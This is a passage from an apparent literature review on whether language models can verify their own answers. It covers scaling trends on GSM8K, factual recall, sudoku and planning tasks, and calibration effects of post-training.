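The selection also removes the errors that a model would be most likely to catch. If an early checkpoint fails a problem and a later one solves it, the selection drops the problem, although the later checkpoint might easily have spotted the early mistake. This leaves the problems that the model never learned to solve and any with a wrong answer key. The 32-billion-parameter model's set shrinks from 68 questions on GSM8K to 50 on the cleaned-up version, so faulty or ambiguous questions may have made up a good part of the GSM8K set. Tsui's results also suggest that natural errors are hard to catch. When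 Tsui moved models' own uncorrected mistakes into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Some recoveries may also be luck. Suppose each 7-billion-parameter checkpoint has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance that all 19 checkpoints fail it is 0.9^19, or about 14%, so the set will include some problems like this. A second attempt at one of them will succeed 10% of the time, even if the model makes no use of its first attempt.

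The three model sizes were also tested on different questions. All the 32-billion-parameter checkpoints failed about 5% of GSM8K, compared with 11% for the 7-billion ones, so the larger model's questions are probably harder on average. Pooling all 40 checkpoints into one correlation could therefore hide an improvement within each training run. Correction may improve more with pretraining than the weak trend for the models' own errors suggests. The strong trend for planted errors may also exaggerate how much judgment improves.

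## Why does scale help little in choosing among recalled facts?

On mathematics problems, Song and colleagues' larger models gained more from filtering their own solutions, relative to the room for improvement. On questions of fact, hardly any model gained anything. Song and colleagues gave base models 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people had typed into Google. The models again sampled 128 answers to each question and judged each answer with a one-token verdict. An answer counted as correct if it matched one of the listed answers. The table has the results for Qwen-2, with the GSM8K gaps for the same verdict format in the last column:

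| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap, top fifth (points) | Gap, scores above 0.8 (points) | GSM8K gap, top fifth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.5% | −0.06 | −0.05 | 3.39 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 5.27 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 | −0.05 | 4.66 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 | −0.05 | 2.38 |

From the smallest model to the largest, pretraining compute rises 84-fold and accuracy more than sixfold, but the gap stays below one point. The same models gained 2.4 to 5.3 points on GSM8K with this format, so they can make some use of it.

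The other model families did no better, and none of the 21 models gained a full point of accuracy from keeping its top-scoring answers. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy by 15 points in Llama 3 and 17 points in Llama 3.1, but it raised the gap for the top fifth of answers by no more than 0.05 points. Keeping the top-scoring answers slightly lowered accuracy for every Qwen-1.5 model.

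Song and colleagues expected scale to help little here, arguing that a model that lacks a fact has nothing else to check its answer against. If so, more compute raises accuracy by giving the model more facts, but doesn't give it a separate way to catch errors.

The experiment is a narrow test of that explanation because it used only one-token verdicts. On GSM8K, that format failed badly for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model, which also has the family's worst result in this experiment, at −1.99 points. The grading may also have hidden some ability, because it counts a model as accepting a wrong answer when the answer is correct but its wording isn't on the list.

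### The conflict with TriviaQA

Kadavath and colleagues' results seem to contradict the claim that scale helps little in choosing among recalled facts. On TriviaQA, which also tests factual recall, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and it did so better in larger models.

Both results can be true if a model can identify the questions it is likely to answer correctly but can't pick the right answer from its own attempts at a single question. Like verifier A in the invented example, such a model would do well when researchers pool the questions, as Kadavath and colleagues did, but would have a gap of zero.

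Neither study tested this interpretation, but it is plausible because P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA before the model had proposed any answer. A score that doesn't depend on the proposed answer can therefore predict fairly well whether the model will be right on trivia, at least after the finetuning that P(IK) needs.

The two experiments also differed in other ways that might explain the conflict. Kadavath and colleagues usually listed five of the model's samples in the prompt, so a repeated name could hint at the right answer. Song and colleagues included only the answer being checked. The experiments also used different questions and sampling temperatures.

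Later work on TriviaQA often leaves the same ambiguity. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on twenty answers per question from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The probe accepted 80% of the answers. Accuracy was 55% across all answers and 64% among the accepted ones. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. But they are totals across all questions, so the whole gain could come from rejecting answers to questions the model didn't know.

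Researchers could test this interpretation by sampling many answers to the same TriviaQA and Natural Questions items from base models in one family that span a wide range of compute. They would compute P(True) for every answer, then report AUROC for all answers pooled together and within each question that has both right and wrong answers. If the interpretation is correct, pooled AUROC will rise with compute while within-question AUROC stays near 0.5. If both rise, the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions probably come from the verdict format or the grading.

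Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) have already built most of this test in *Inside-Out*. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They scored the answers separately by P(True), likelihood and a probe, then calculated for each question how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one. However, they tested only three post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results can't show a trend with compute.

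### Missing facts and unreachable ones

In all three models that Gekhman and colleagues tested, the probe ranked answers to the same question better than P(True) or likelihood did. Its average advantage over the best of the other scores was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. So a model's activations can contain information about which answer is right that is missing from its verdict.

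*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) provides similar evidence. When a probe chose among thirty answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, accuracy rose on every task. On TriviaQA, the probe helped little with questions the model usually answered correctly, but it sometimes raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on questions the model usually got wrong or answered inconsistently.

These results count against the simplest version of Song and colleagues' explanation, that a wrong answer means the model lacks the fact. But they don't show that a model can use the information when asked to judge an answer. Researchers train probes on answers already marked right or wrong, so a probe may also learn what wrong answers tend to look like.

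Even a perfect judge can choose only from the answers it is given. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. When they added the correct answer by hand, the probe scored it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions, although the model had never produced it. Choosing among the answers the models did produce improved accuracy by 12% relative to always taking the most likely token. If the missing answers had been among the samples, the relative improvement would have been about 40 percentage points higher.

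Larger models seem to fail more because they can't access facts they have stored than because they lack the facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply the missing name after reading the passage that led up to it. It counted the fact as known only if the model could usually answer four separate questions about it, two of which asked about the fact in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club.

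GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. With reasoning, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. The models found reversed questions harder to answer, but when the questions were multiple-choice, they did no worse on the reversed versions than on the originals. A model can therefore recognize a right answer that it fails to recall, provided that someone else supplies it.

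### Teaching models invented facts

Researchers rarely know how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data. *The Future of Facts* avoids this problem by using 150 invented facts, one of which is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten differently worded statements of each fact. The training text contained no questions. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure (generation) and to judge whether a proposed cure was correct (verification).

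In every model, verification improved before generation. For a time, a model could confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure but almost never produced the name itself. This gap then shrank as both abilities approached their maximum, usually sooner in the larger model of each pair. Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, still had a gap at the end. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, with no visible change when the gap opened or closed.

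The false statements may have made verification look easier than it is. The ones described in the appendix pair the invented drug with a real disease, such as malaria. A model could reject that pairing using what it learned about malaria, or because only one of the names is unfamiliar. Choosing between two invented cures for the same invented disease would be harder, and closer to what a model does when it checks its own guesses.

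The researchers next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Verification held up best in the larger models and in those trained longest on the invented facts. Size does help verification here, but the experiment measures how well a model retains a fact, not how well it chooses among its own answers.

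In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the answer in every training statement and continued training. The models soon gave the new answer and stopped giving the old one. But when asked about either answer, they labeled it correct. None of the new statements labeled the old answer wrong, so nothing in training taught the models to reject it. If such a model did sample both answers, its verdicts would not show which one was current.

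### From rare facts to well-covered ones

The researchers looked for the same pattern in flagship models from OpenAI and Google, using events from 2002 to 2024. They asked for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which the media cover heavily, for basketball scores, which get less coverage, and for winning lottery numbers, which get very little. They also asked each model to judge correct values and altered ones.

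The results fell into three stages as coverage increased. With very little coverage, models could neither produce nor verify the value. With more, they could verify it but often not produce it, and with the most, they could do both. Models tended to reach later stages for recent events than for old ones, and for share prices than for basketball scores. They did not reach the third stage for lottery numbers from any year.

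The middle regime can be useful. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. If two people each proposed a score and only one was right, the model would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases, assuming its two verdicts are independent.

The flagship models also had some trouble with outdated answers about facts that change often. When asked whether a song had held a certain place in the US charts in a given week, they were less likely to reject the song that held that place the week before or after than to reject a random song from the top ten.

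Averaged over share prices, basketball and the lottery, the results by model size were:

| Model | Values produced correctly | Verdicts correct | Difference (points) | Verdicts above chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 | 23 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | 33 | 13 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | 39 | −11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 | 32 |
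| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 | 17 |

In each family, the larger model gives better verdicts relative to chance. The paper reports that the difference between verification and generation widens as models get smaller, but this doesn't show that small models are relatively good judges. Guessing alone produces a large difference, because it gets 50% of the verdicts right but almost none of the values. GPT 5.4 Nano has the largest difference in the table even though its verdicts are worse than chance. The smaller models were trained partly on the outputs of larger ones, so these rows don't isolate the effect of size or pretraining compute.

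### Other people's candidates and a model's own

A model can thus be good at judging values that other people propose and still gain nothing from judging its own samples. The basketball figures show how. Suppose that GPT 5.4 judged its own answers as accurately as it judged the proposed scores, accepting 80% of the right ones and 12% of the wrong ones. The benefit would depend on how its right answers were spread across games:

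| How the model reaches 50% accuracy | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|
| Right half of the time on every game | 87% |
| Always right on half of the games, always wrong on the rest | 50% |

In the second row, the verdicts are just as good, but the model's sampled answers for each game are either all right or all wrong, so choosing among them can't help. When they are all wrong, a person who proposes the correct score gives the model a right answer that its samples lack.

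The model's own errors are also likely to be harder to reject than the false basketball scores, which the researchers made by randomly changing real scores by up to ten points. If the model accepted its own errors as often as correct scores, the gain in the first row would disappear too. Phalod's weak P(True) results on TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are popular misconceptions, are consistent with this explanation.

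*The Future of Facts* offers another explanation for Song and colleagues' result: the models had seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough in training to generate them as well as they could verify them. This can't be true of most of the questions, because even the largest Qwen-2 model gave wrong answers more than half of the time. More likely, the model reliably produces some facts, lacks others, and would recognise still others but almost never samples them. Filtering the model's samples would help little in any of these cases. The paper didn't test selection among a model's own samples, so its results neither confirm nor refute the near-zero gaps.

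### What larger models do gain

Scale does increase the number of facts a model can produce. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas. An automated service checked the resulting 8,913 references against publication databases. Each reference got a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance.

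For 16 models with published sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the formula

score = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often it occurs in training text. P is the number of parameters, which has to be in billions for the coefficients to give sensible scores. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, so improvement is slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

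If a model scores 0.5 on a topic, a model with ten times the parameters would score about 0.81 on it, while the original model would score 0.61 on a topic with ten times the publications. A model needs roughly twice the parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth of the publications. Model size accounts for 42% of the variation in scores, and topic frequency for a further 18%. The rest includes large differences between models of the same size, presumably because of their training.

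Larger models also recall more obscure papers. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. This suggests how accuracy can rise without a larger gap. If a larger model nearly always produces a fact that a smaller one never produces, it answers more questions correctly but still rarely has a mix of right and wrong answers to choose from. Smith and colleagues took only one list per topic from each model, so they could not measure how often the answers were mixed.

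The study is observational, and larger models may also have had better training data. Its formula uses parameter count rather than pretraining compute, and it covers only scholarly references. Within these limits, even very large models still struggle with rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout, a topic with 32 publications. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic. The formula's rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, but both figures are far larger than any model they tested.

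## Why do only some large models check puzzle solutions well?

Most of the 21 base models that Song and colleagues tested on sudoku gained nothing from judging their own grids. This is surprising because if checking is easier than solving on any task, it should be on sudoku. Unlike a trivia answer, a finished grid can be checked using only the grid and its clues.

### What the theory promises

In generalised sudoku, which allows larger and smaller grids, a grid of n by n cells has n rows, n columns and n blocks to check. *Position* (2026), a paper on solving such puzzles with neural networks, describes a checking procedure that takes on the order of n² steps. Reading every row, column and block takes 3n² steps, which is 48 for a 4 by 4 grid and 243 for a 9 by 9 one, and comparing the grid with the clues adds at most n² more. Solving generalised sudoku, by contrast, is NP-hard.

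But this theory describes how the work grows with the size of the grid, and Song and colleagues used only 4 by 4 puzzles. A grid of that size can be validly filled in just 288 ways, so a program could solve any of these puzzles by comparing the clues with each one. The theory also assumes that the checker reads the digits correctly.

### One grid, nineteen checks

Song and colleagues' instructions for judging grids come with a worked check of this puzzle, where 0 marks an empty cell:

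```
Puzzle         Proposed solution
0 3 | 0 0      4 3 | 1 2
2 1 | 0 0      2 1 | 3 1
----+----      ----+----
0 0 | 0 1      3 4 | 2 1
1 0 | 4 3      1 2 | 4 3
```

The proposed solution has one wrong digit, the 1 at the end of the second row, which should be a 4. A full check first compares the seven clues with the solution, and all seven match. It then looks for repeated digits in the four rows, four columns and four blocks. The second row, the last column and the top right block each contain two 1s, and the other nine groups have no repeats.

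To accept a correct grid, a model must get all 19 of these checks right. If it gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it accepts only 0.95^19, or 38%, of correct grids. At 99%, it accepts 83%. It is much less likely to accept a wrong grid by accident, because it would have to miss the repeated digit three times. Independent errors would therefore make a model reject many correct grids, but nearly all the grids it accepted would be correct, and the gap would be large.

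A misreading does more damage when the model repeats it. If a model copies out the wrong 1 as a 4 and works from its copy, it will find no error in the row, column or block. In the paper, the solution printed above the worked check differs in three cells from the one the check describes, which is the one shown here. Compared with the printed solution, six of the 19 checks are wrong, although the final verdict, "Incorrect", is still right. This may only be a misprint, but if the models saw the same version, they were learning from an example that misreads its grid.

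### The results on 288 puzzles

Each model wrote 128 solutions to each of 288 puzzles, then reasoned through each solution and gave a one-word verdict. The table lists the Qwen-2 family and every other model with more than 30 billion parameters:

| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion | 0.66% | 0.57% | −0.09 | −0.15% |
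| Qwen-2, 1.5 billion | 0.62% | 0.66% | 0.04 | −0.61% |
| Qwen-2, 7 billion | 2.09% | 2.02% | −0.07 | −0.01% |
| Qwen-2, 72 billion | 8.82% | 25.81% | 16.99 | 20.81% |
| Qwen-1.5, 32 billion | 2.67% | 2.74% | 0.07 | −1.25% |
| Qwen-1.5, 72 billion | 2.02% | 3.25% | 1.23 | 1.14% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.86% | 0.00% | −0.86 | −3.57% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 1.63% | 0.79% | −0.84 | −36.12% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.68% | 7.18% | 5.50 | 6.87% |
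| Yi-1.5, 34 billion | 4.48% | 2.73% | −1.75 | −0.77% |

The largest Qwen-2 model nearly tripled its accuracy, a far bigger gain than any model made on GSM8K, while the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. The post-trained versions showed the same pattern, with a gap of 23.0 points at 72 billion parameters and 0.1 at 7 billion. Llama 3.1 more than quadrupled its accuracy, though its starting accuracy was very low.

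Size alone is not enough for a model to check solutions well. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also have 70 billion parameters, and filtering made both less accurate. Llama 2's accuracy after filtering was zero to two decimal places, so filtering removed almost all of its roughly 300 correct grids. Skill at solving puzzles isn't enough either. Yi-1.5 solved more puzzles than any model except the largest Qwen-2, but it lost more accuracy from filtering than any other model in the table.

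Some of the smaller gains mean very little. Each puzzle counts for 0.35 points of accuracy, and if a model accepts only one of its 128 solutions to a puzzle and that one is correct, its accuracy on the puzzle rises to 100%. The largest Qwen-1.5 model's gain of 1.23 points equals three or four puzzles. Llama 3.1's gain equals about 16 puzzles and the largest Qwen-2 model's about 49, which is too many to attribute to a few lucky verdicts.

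The relative gap is even less reliable here, since a single puzzle could account for all of Llama 3's −36%. The gap and the relative gap can also have opposite signs. Filtering doubled the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter Yi-1.5 model, from 0.59% to 1.18%, but its relative gap was −0.94%.

### Familiarity with the task

Song and colleagues suspect that most models saw people checking mathematics but not sudoku during pretraining. To check a sudoku, a model would then have to work out how to apply the rules from the instructions alone, which may take reasoning ability that only the strongest models have. They call their analysis largely post hoc and didn't search any training data for sudoku checks.

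The two newer Llama models fit this idea but don't prove it. They are the same size, and with reasoned scores they gained almost the same on GSM8K, 2.59 and 2.71 points. On sudoku, one lost 0.84 points and the other gained 5.50. Something other than size and general checking skill must differ between them, possibly their exposure to puzzles or how well they follow a long set of instructions.

Training directly on a task can make up for much of what a small network lacks in size. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, with only 1 to 16 million parameters to check sudoku solutions. A rule-based program labelled each solving step on a 9 by 9 grid by whether it changed an existing digit or created a duplicate, and the networks learned to predict the labels. Because these networks could do little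 else, the result doesn't show what a general model learns from web text, but it is strong evidence that checking sudoku doesn't require tens of billions of parameters.

### GPT-4 and the disguised blocks

Earlier work had found similar failures on other puzzles. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argued that the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes from complexity theory, and should be irrelevant to a model that mostly retrieves patterns resembling its training text. They tested GPT-4 on four tasks whose solutions a program can check exactly. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same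 problem with the names of the actions and objects disguised.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate prompt, and tried again with its criticism included in the prompt until it accepted a solution or ran out of attempts. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4's judgments with those of an exact checker, which returned only whether each attempt was right. They also tested GPT-4's judgments separately on a mix of prepared solutions and its own.

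| Task | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solved at first attempt | Solved with own verdicts | Solved with exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 4% | 7% | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 85% | 19% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 3% | 0.5% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct solution, usually by claiming that two points of the same colour were connected when they weren't. It then moved on to worse attempts. Its verdicts were 72% accurate, while rejecting every solution would have been 76% accurate.

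The contrast between the last two rows is the best evidence here that familiarity matters. The disguise doesn't change the logic, so a plan takes as many steps to check as before, but the share of correct plans that GPT-4 accepted fell from 85% to 3%. Unfamiliar wording may not fully explain the drop, since some of the substitute names are ordinary words with misleading meanings, such as "succumb".

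GPT-4 was also worse at checking its own work than at checking random expressions. In Game of 24, it correctly judged 95.5% of the random expressions but only 71% of its own.

When GPT-4 was asked to reason step by step before judging Game of 24 solutions, it accepted 96% of correct solutions and almost no wrong ones, and the share of problems it solved using its own verdicts rose from 3% to 32%. In graph colouring, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of correct solutions it accepted from 4% to 40%, but it still solved no problems.

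### Better instructions and newer models

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) replied directly to these results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. On the same type of Blocksworld problem, with three to five blocks, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model judged each plan five times and used the majority verdict. With an exact checker in the same loop, accuracy reached 91.5%. On a disguised version of the problem, the model's own verdicts raised accuracy from 22.3% to 37.8%, as much as the exact checker did.

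Much of the improvement came from the prompt. It told the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, verify that they held, and write out the state that resulted. Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of these instructions, using harder problems with up to seven blocks:

| Instructions for checking a plan | First attempt | After ten rounds of self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the domain and the step-by-step procedure | 55.7% | 79.5% |
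| Procedure without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Only told to verify each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only told to verify the plan by reasoning | 56.1% | 57.5% |

Every row uses the same model, so a researcher who tried only the last prompt would have concluded that it could barely check plans. Instructions don't help every model much, though. Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, gained nothing on Blocksworld and only a little on a delivery-planning task, and Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that larger, more capable models are better at self-improvement. Song and colleagues also spelled out the rules in their sudoku prompt and asked for each group to be checked, but most of their models still failed.

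Reasoning models have since proved much better at planning than earlier results suggested. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new planning problems, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234. They also replaced every name with random characters, the disguise that had made GPT-4's verdicts unreliable. GPT-4.1 then solved none and GPT-5 fell to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

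In this experiment, the models only wrote plans, and a program checked them. But some of the valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, and a model can hardly write one without keeping track of which actions are allowed at each point, which is what checking a plan involves. Newer models still submit solutions to combinatorial problems that fail an exact check. In *MathConstraint* (2026), GPT-5.5 did this on 44 of 329 problems, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B did it on 70. Lu and colleagues found that sudoku is among the tasks where a verifier helps most, so an extra check may be worth having on such problems even when the solver is good.

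### A threshold or a floor?

The sudoku results show nothing up to 7 billion parameters, then a sudden jump. Smooth improvement can look like a threshold of this kind if the measure stays near zero until a model is fairly good. Solve rates on long puzzles behave this way. If a puzzle takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves 0.5% of puzzles. At 95% it solves 8%, and at 99% it solves 61%. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), which tested 51 models on logic puzzles, found almost exactly this pattern. Models released before late 2024 solved practically none, OpenAI's o3 solved 3% in early 2025, and rates rose sharply from about November 2025. Steady progress on single steps could have produced that curve.

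The gap has a floor of its own, because a filter can only keep correct grids that the model has written. Dividing by the room for improvement corrects for a high starting accuracy and does nothing for a low one. To see how much this matters, let r be the number of times likelier a model is to accept a correct grid than a wrong one. If all puzzles were alike, filtering would raise accuracy from a to b according to

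b ÷ (1 − b) = r × a ÷ (1 − a).

For the largest Qwen-2 model, r comes to about 3.6. Suppose its smaller siblings had judged their grids equally well:

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap if r were 3.6 (points) | Actual gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.66% | 1.7 | −0.09 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62% | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 2.09% | 5.0 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 8.82% | 17.0 | 16.99 |

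The shortage of correct grids would have reduced the smaller models' gains, but not eliminated them. At 7 billion parameters, a model that judged as well as the largest one should have gained about five points. Llama 3.1 gained 5.5 points from an even lower accuracy. So the smaller Qwen-2 models did judge worse, and the shortage can't be the main reason they failed.

It is still unclear how suddenly the ability appears. Song and colleagues tested no Qwen-2 model between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and r could have risen gradually over that tenfold increase in compute. The Qwen-1.5 family has models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, but even its largest barely improved. A better test would give every model in a family the same set of grids, half correct and half with a single wrong digit, and record the true and false positive rates and how often each of the 19 checks was right. If accuracy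 on single checks improves steadily while accuracy on whole grids jumps, the threshold comes from having to get many checks right at once.

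## Does the trend survive training after pretraining?

The relative gap rises with pretraining compute in base models, which few people use directly. Post-training changes both a model's answers and its verdicts on them, so the trend could weaken or disappear in the assistants built from these models.

### The first warnings

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested an assistant they had trained from their base models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its probabilities were badly calibrated, which they expected because reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward.

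Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration on three evaluations by raising the temperature to 2.5, which turns a 99% verdict into an 86% one. When there are only two possible verdicts, this change never reorders the scores or moves a score across 0.5. Overconfidence of this kind therefore doesn't harm AUROC or a filter at 0.5, although it would affect a filter at 0.8. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature change can't undo.

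When Song and colleagues repeated part of their scaling experiment on post-trained models, the relative gap didn't rise with compute in Qwen-1.5-Chat on GSM8K or in Qwen-2.5-Instruct on MATH. Even accuracy didn't rise steadily with size in the Qwen-1.5-Chat models. The gap did rise in Llama-2-Chat, but that family has only three models, so the rise could be chance. Song and colleagues had expected noisier results because post-training adds many differences between models. They also note that the training of some newer models, such as Llama 3.1, already includes a round of self-improvement, which may use up part of the gain they were trying to measure.

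### Calibration in newer models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models. For each MMLU exam question, they asked for P(True) on all four options in turn, so the models were judging other people's answers. Lower is better in every column:

| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Brier, base | Brier, post-trained |
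|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.193 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.099 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.188 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.180 | 0.317 |

Post-training made all six models' Brier scores worse, and the Gemma models' much worse. Still, the larger model in each family has the better score both before and after post-training, so the benefit of size seems to survive. One option in four is correct, so a constant P(True) of 0.25 would score 0.1875, and after post-training only the larger Llama model beats that.

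Reasoning models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones. A common algorithm for this is GRPO. It samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

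If two answers out of eight are right, the right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The reward doesn't depend on how confident the model was, so a confident error gets the same penalty as a hesitant one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models became more confident during this kind of training and that their overconfidence grew. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning on examples did, but left the models much worse calibrated.

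The results in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) look more favourable, but calibration error probably fell only because accuracy rose more than confidence. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, reinforcement learning lowered calibration error from 34.4 to 31.5 points and raised accuracy from 59.3% to 64.2%. AUROC rose slightly, from 0.719 to 0.732. If the model was overconfident almost everywhere, its average confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error, or 94% before training and 96% after, so it probably became more confident here too.

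Fine-tuning the same starting model to state its confidence more accurately worked much better, with a calibration error of 14.2 points and an AUROC of 0.799. But on GSM8K, where the model was right 94% of the time, it raised the calibration error from 3.4 to 30.6 points.

### 37 models on nine benchmarks

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest study of post-trained models as verifiers. They tested 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from seven families, counting base and post-trained versions as separate families. The nine benchmarks were GSM8K, AIME competition problems, sudoku, logic formulas (3SAT), matrix multiplication, common-sense questions, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and the science and social science parts of MMLU.

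Each verifier judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. The main results cover 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, along with DeepSeek models distilled from its reasoning model R1.

Larger models judged answers more accurately but often accepted more wrong answers, particularly their own or those from their model family. The models that solved the most problems were the most likely to accept their own errors, but slightly less likely than other models to accept errors from other families. Verifier gain, the rise in accuracy from keeping only accepted answers, was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from checking their own answers.

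Verification helped most on AIME, GSM8K, 3SAT and sudoku. It helped less on matrix multiplication, where checking a product more or less means redoing it, and on knowledge questions, consistent with the near-zero gaps Song and colleagues found on Natural Questions. Models judged answers more accurately on tasks they solved better, but their gain from self-verification was unrelated to how easy the task was.

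### Is there a contradiction?

Lu and colleagues acknowledge an apparent conflict with Song and colleagues, whose larger models gained more from self-verification. Part of the conflict comes from the measures. Song and colleagues' trend appeared only in the relative gap, while verifier gain is an absolute measure. Two invented models show how the measures can disagree:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
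|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all answers | 40% | 90% |
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 97% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Verdicts that are right | 68% | 91% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 57% | 94% |
| Verifier gain | 17 points | 4 points |
| Gain as a share of the room for improvement | 29% | 36% |

In line with Lu and colleagues' findings, the larger model gives more accurate verdicts but accepts more of its errors and gains less. Yet its gain relative to the room for improvement is higher, as in Song and colleagues' trend. Lu and colleagues don't report this relative gain, so it isn't clear how much of the conflict would remain if both studies used the same measure.

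It probably wouldn't disappear, because a gain close to zero is small by either measure unless the model makes very few mistakes. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 and DeepSeek gain so little because they already check their work while solving the problem. To test this, they searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "I made". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the two families that gained more from a second check.

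The comparison covers four model families, and the two that check themselves are also better at solving problems and had different training. A phrase like "wait" also doesn't show that a check helped.

### What do the unprompted checks achieve?

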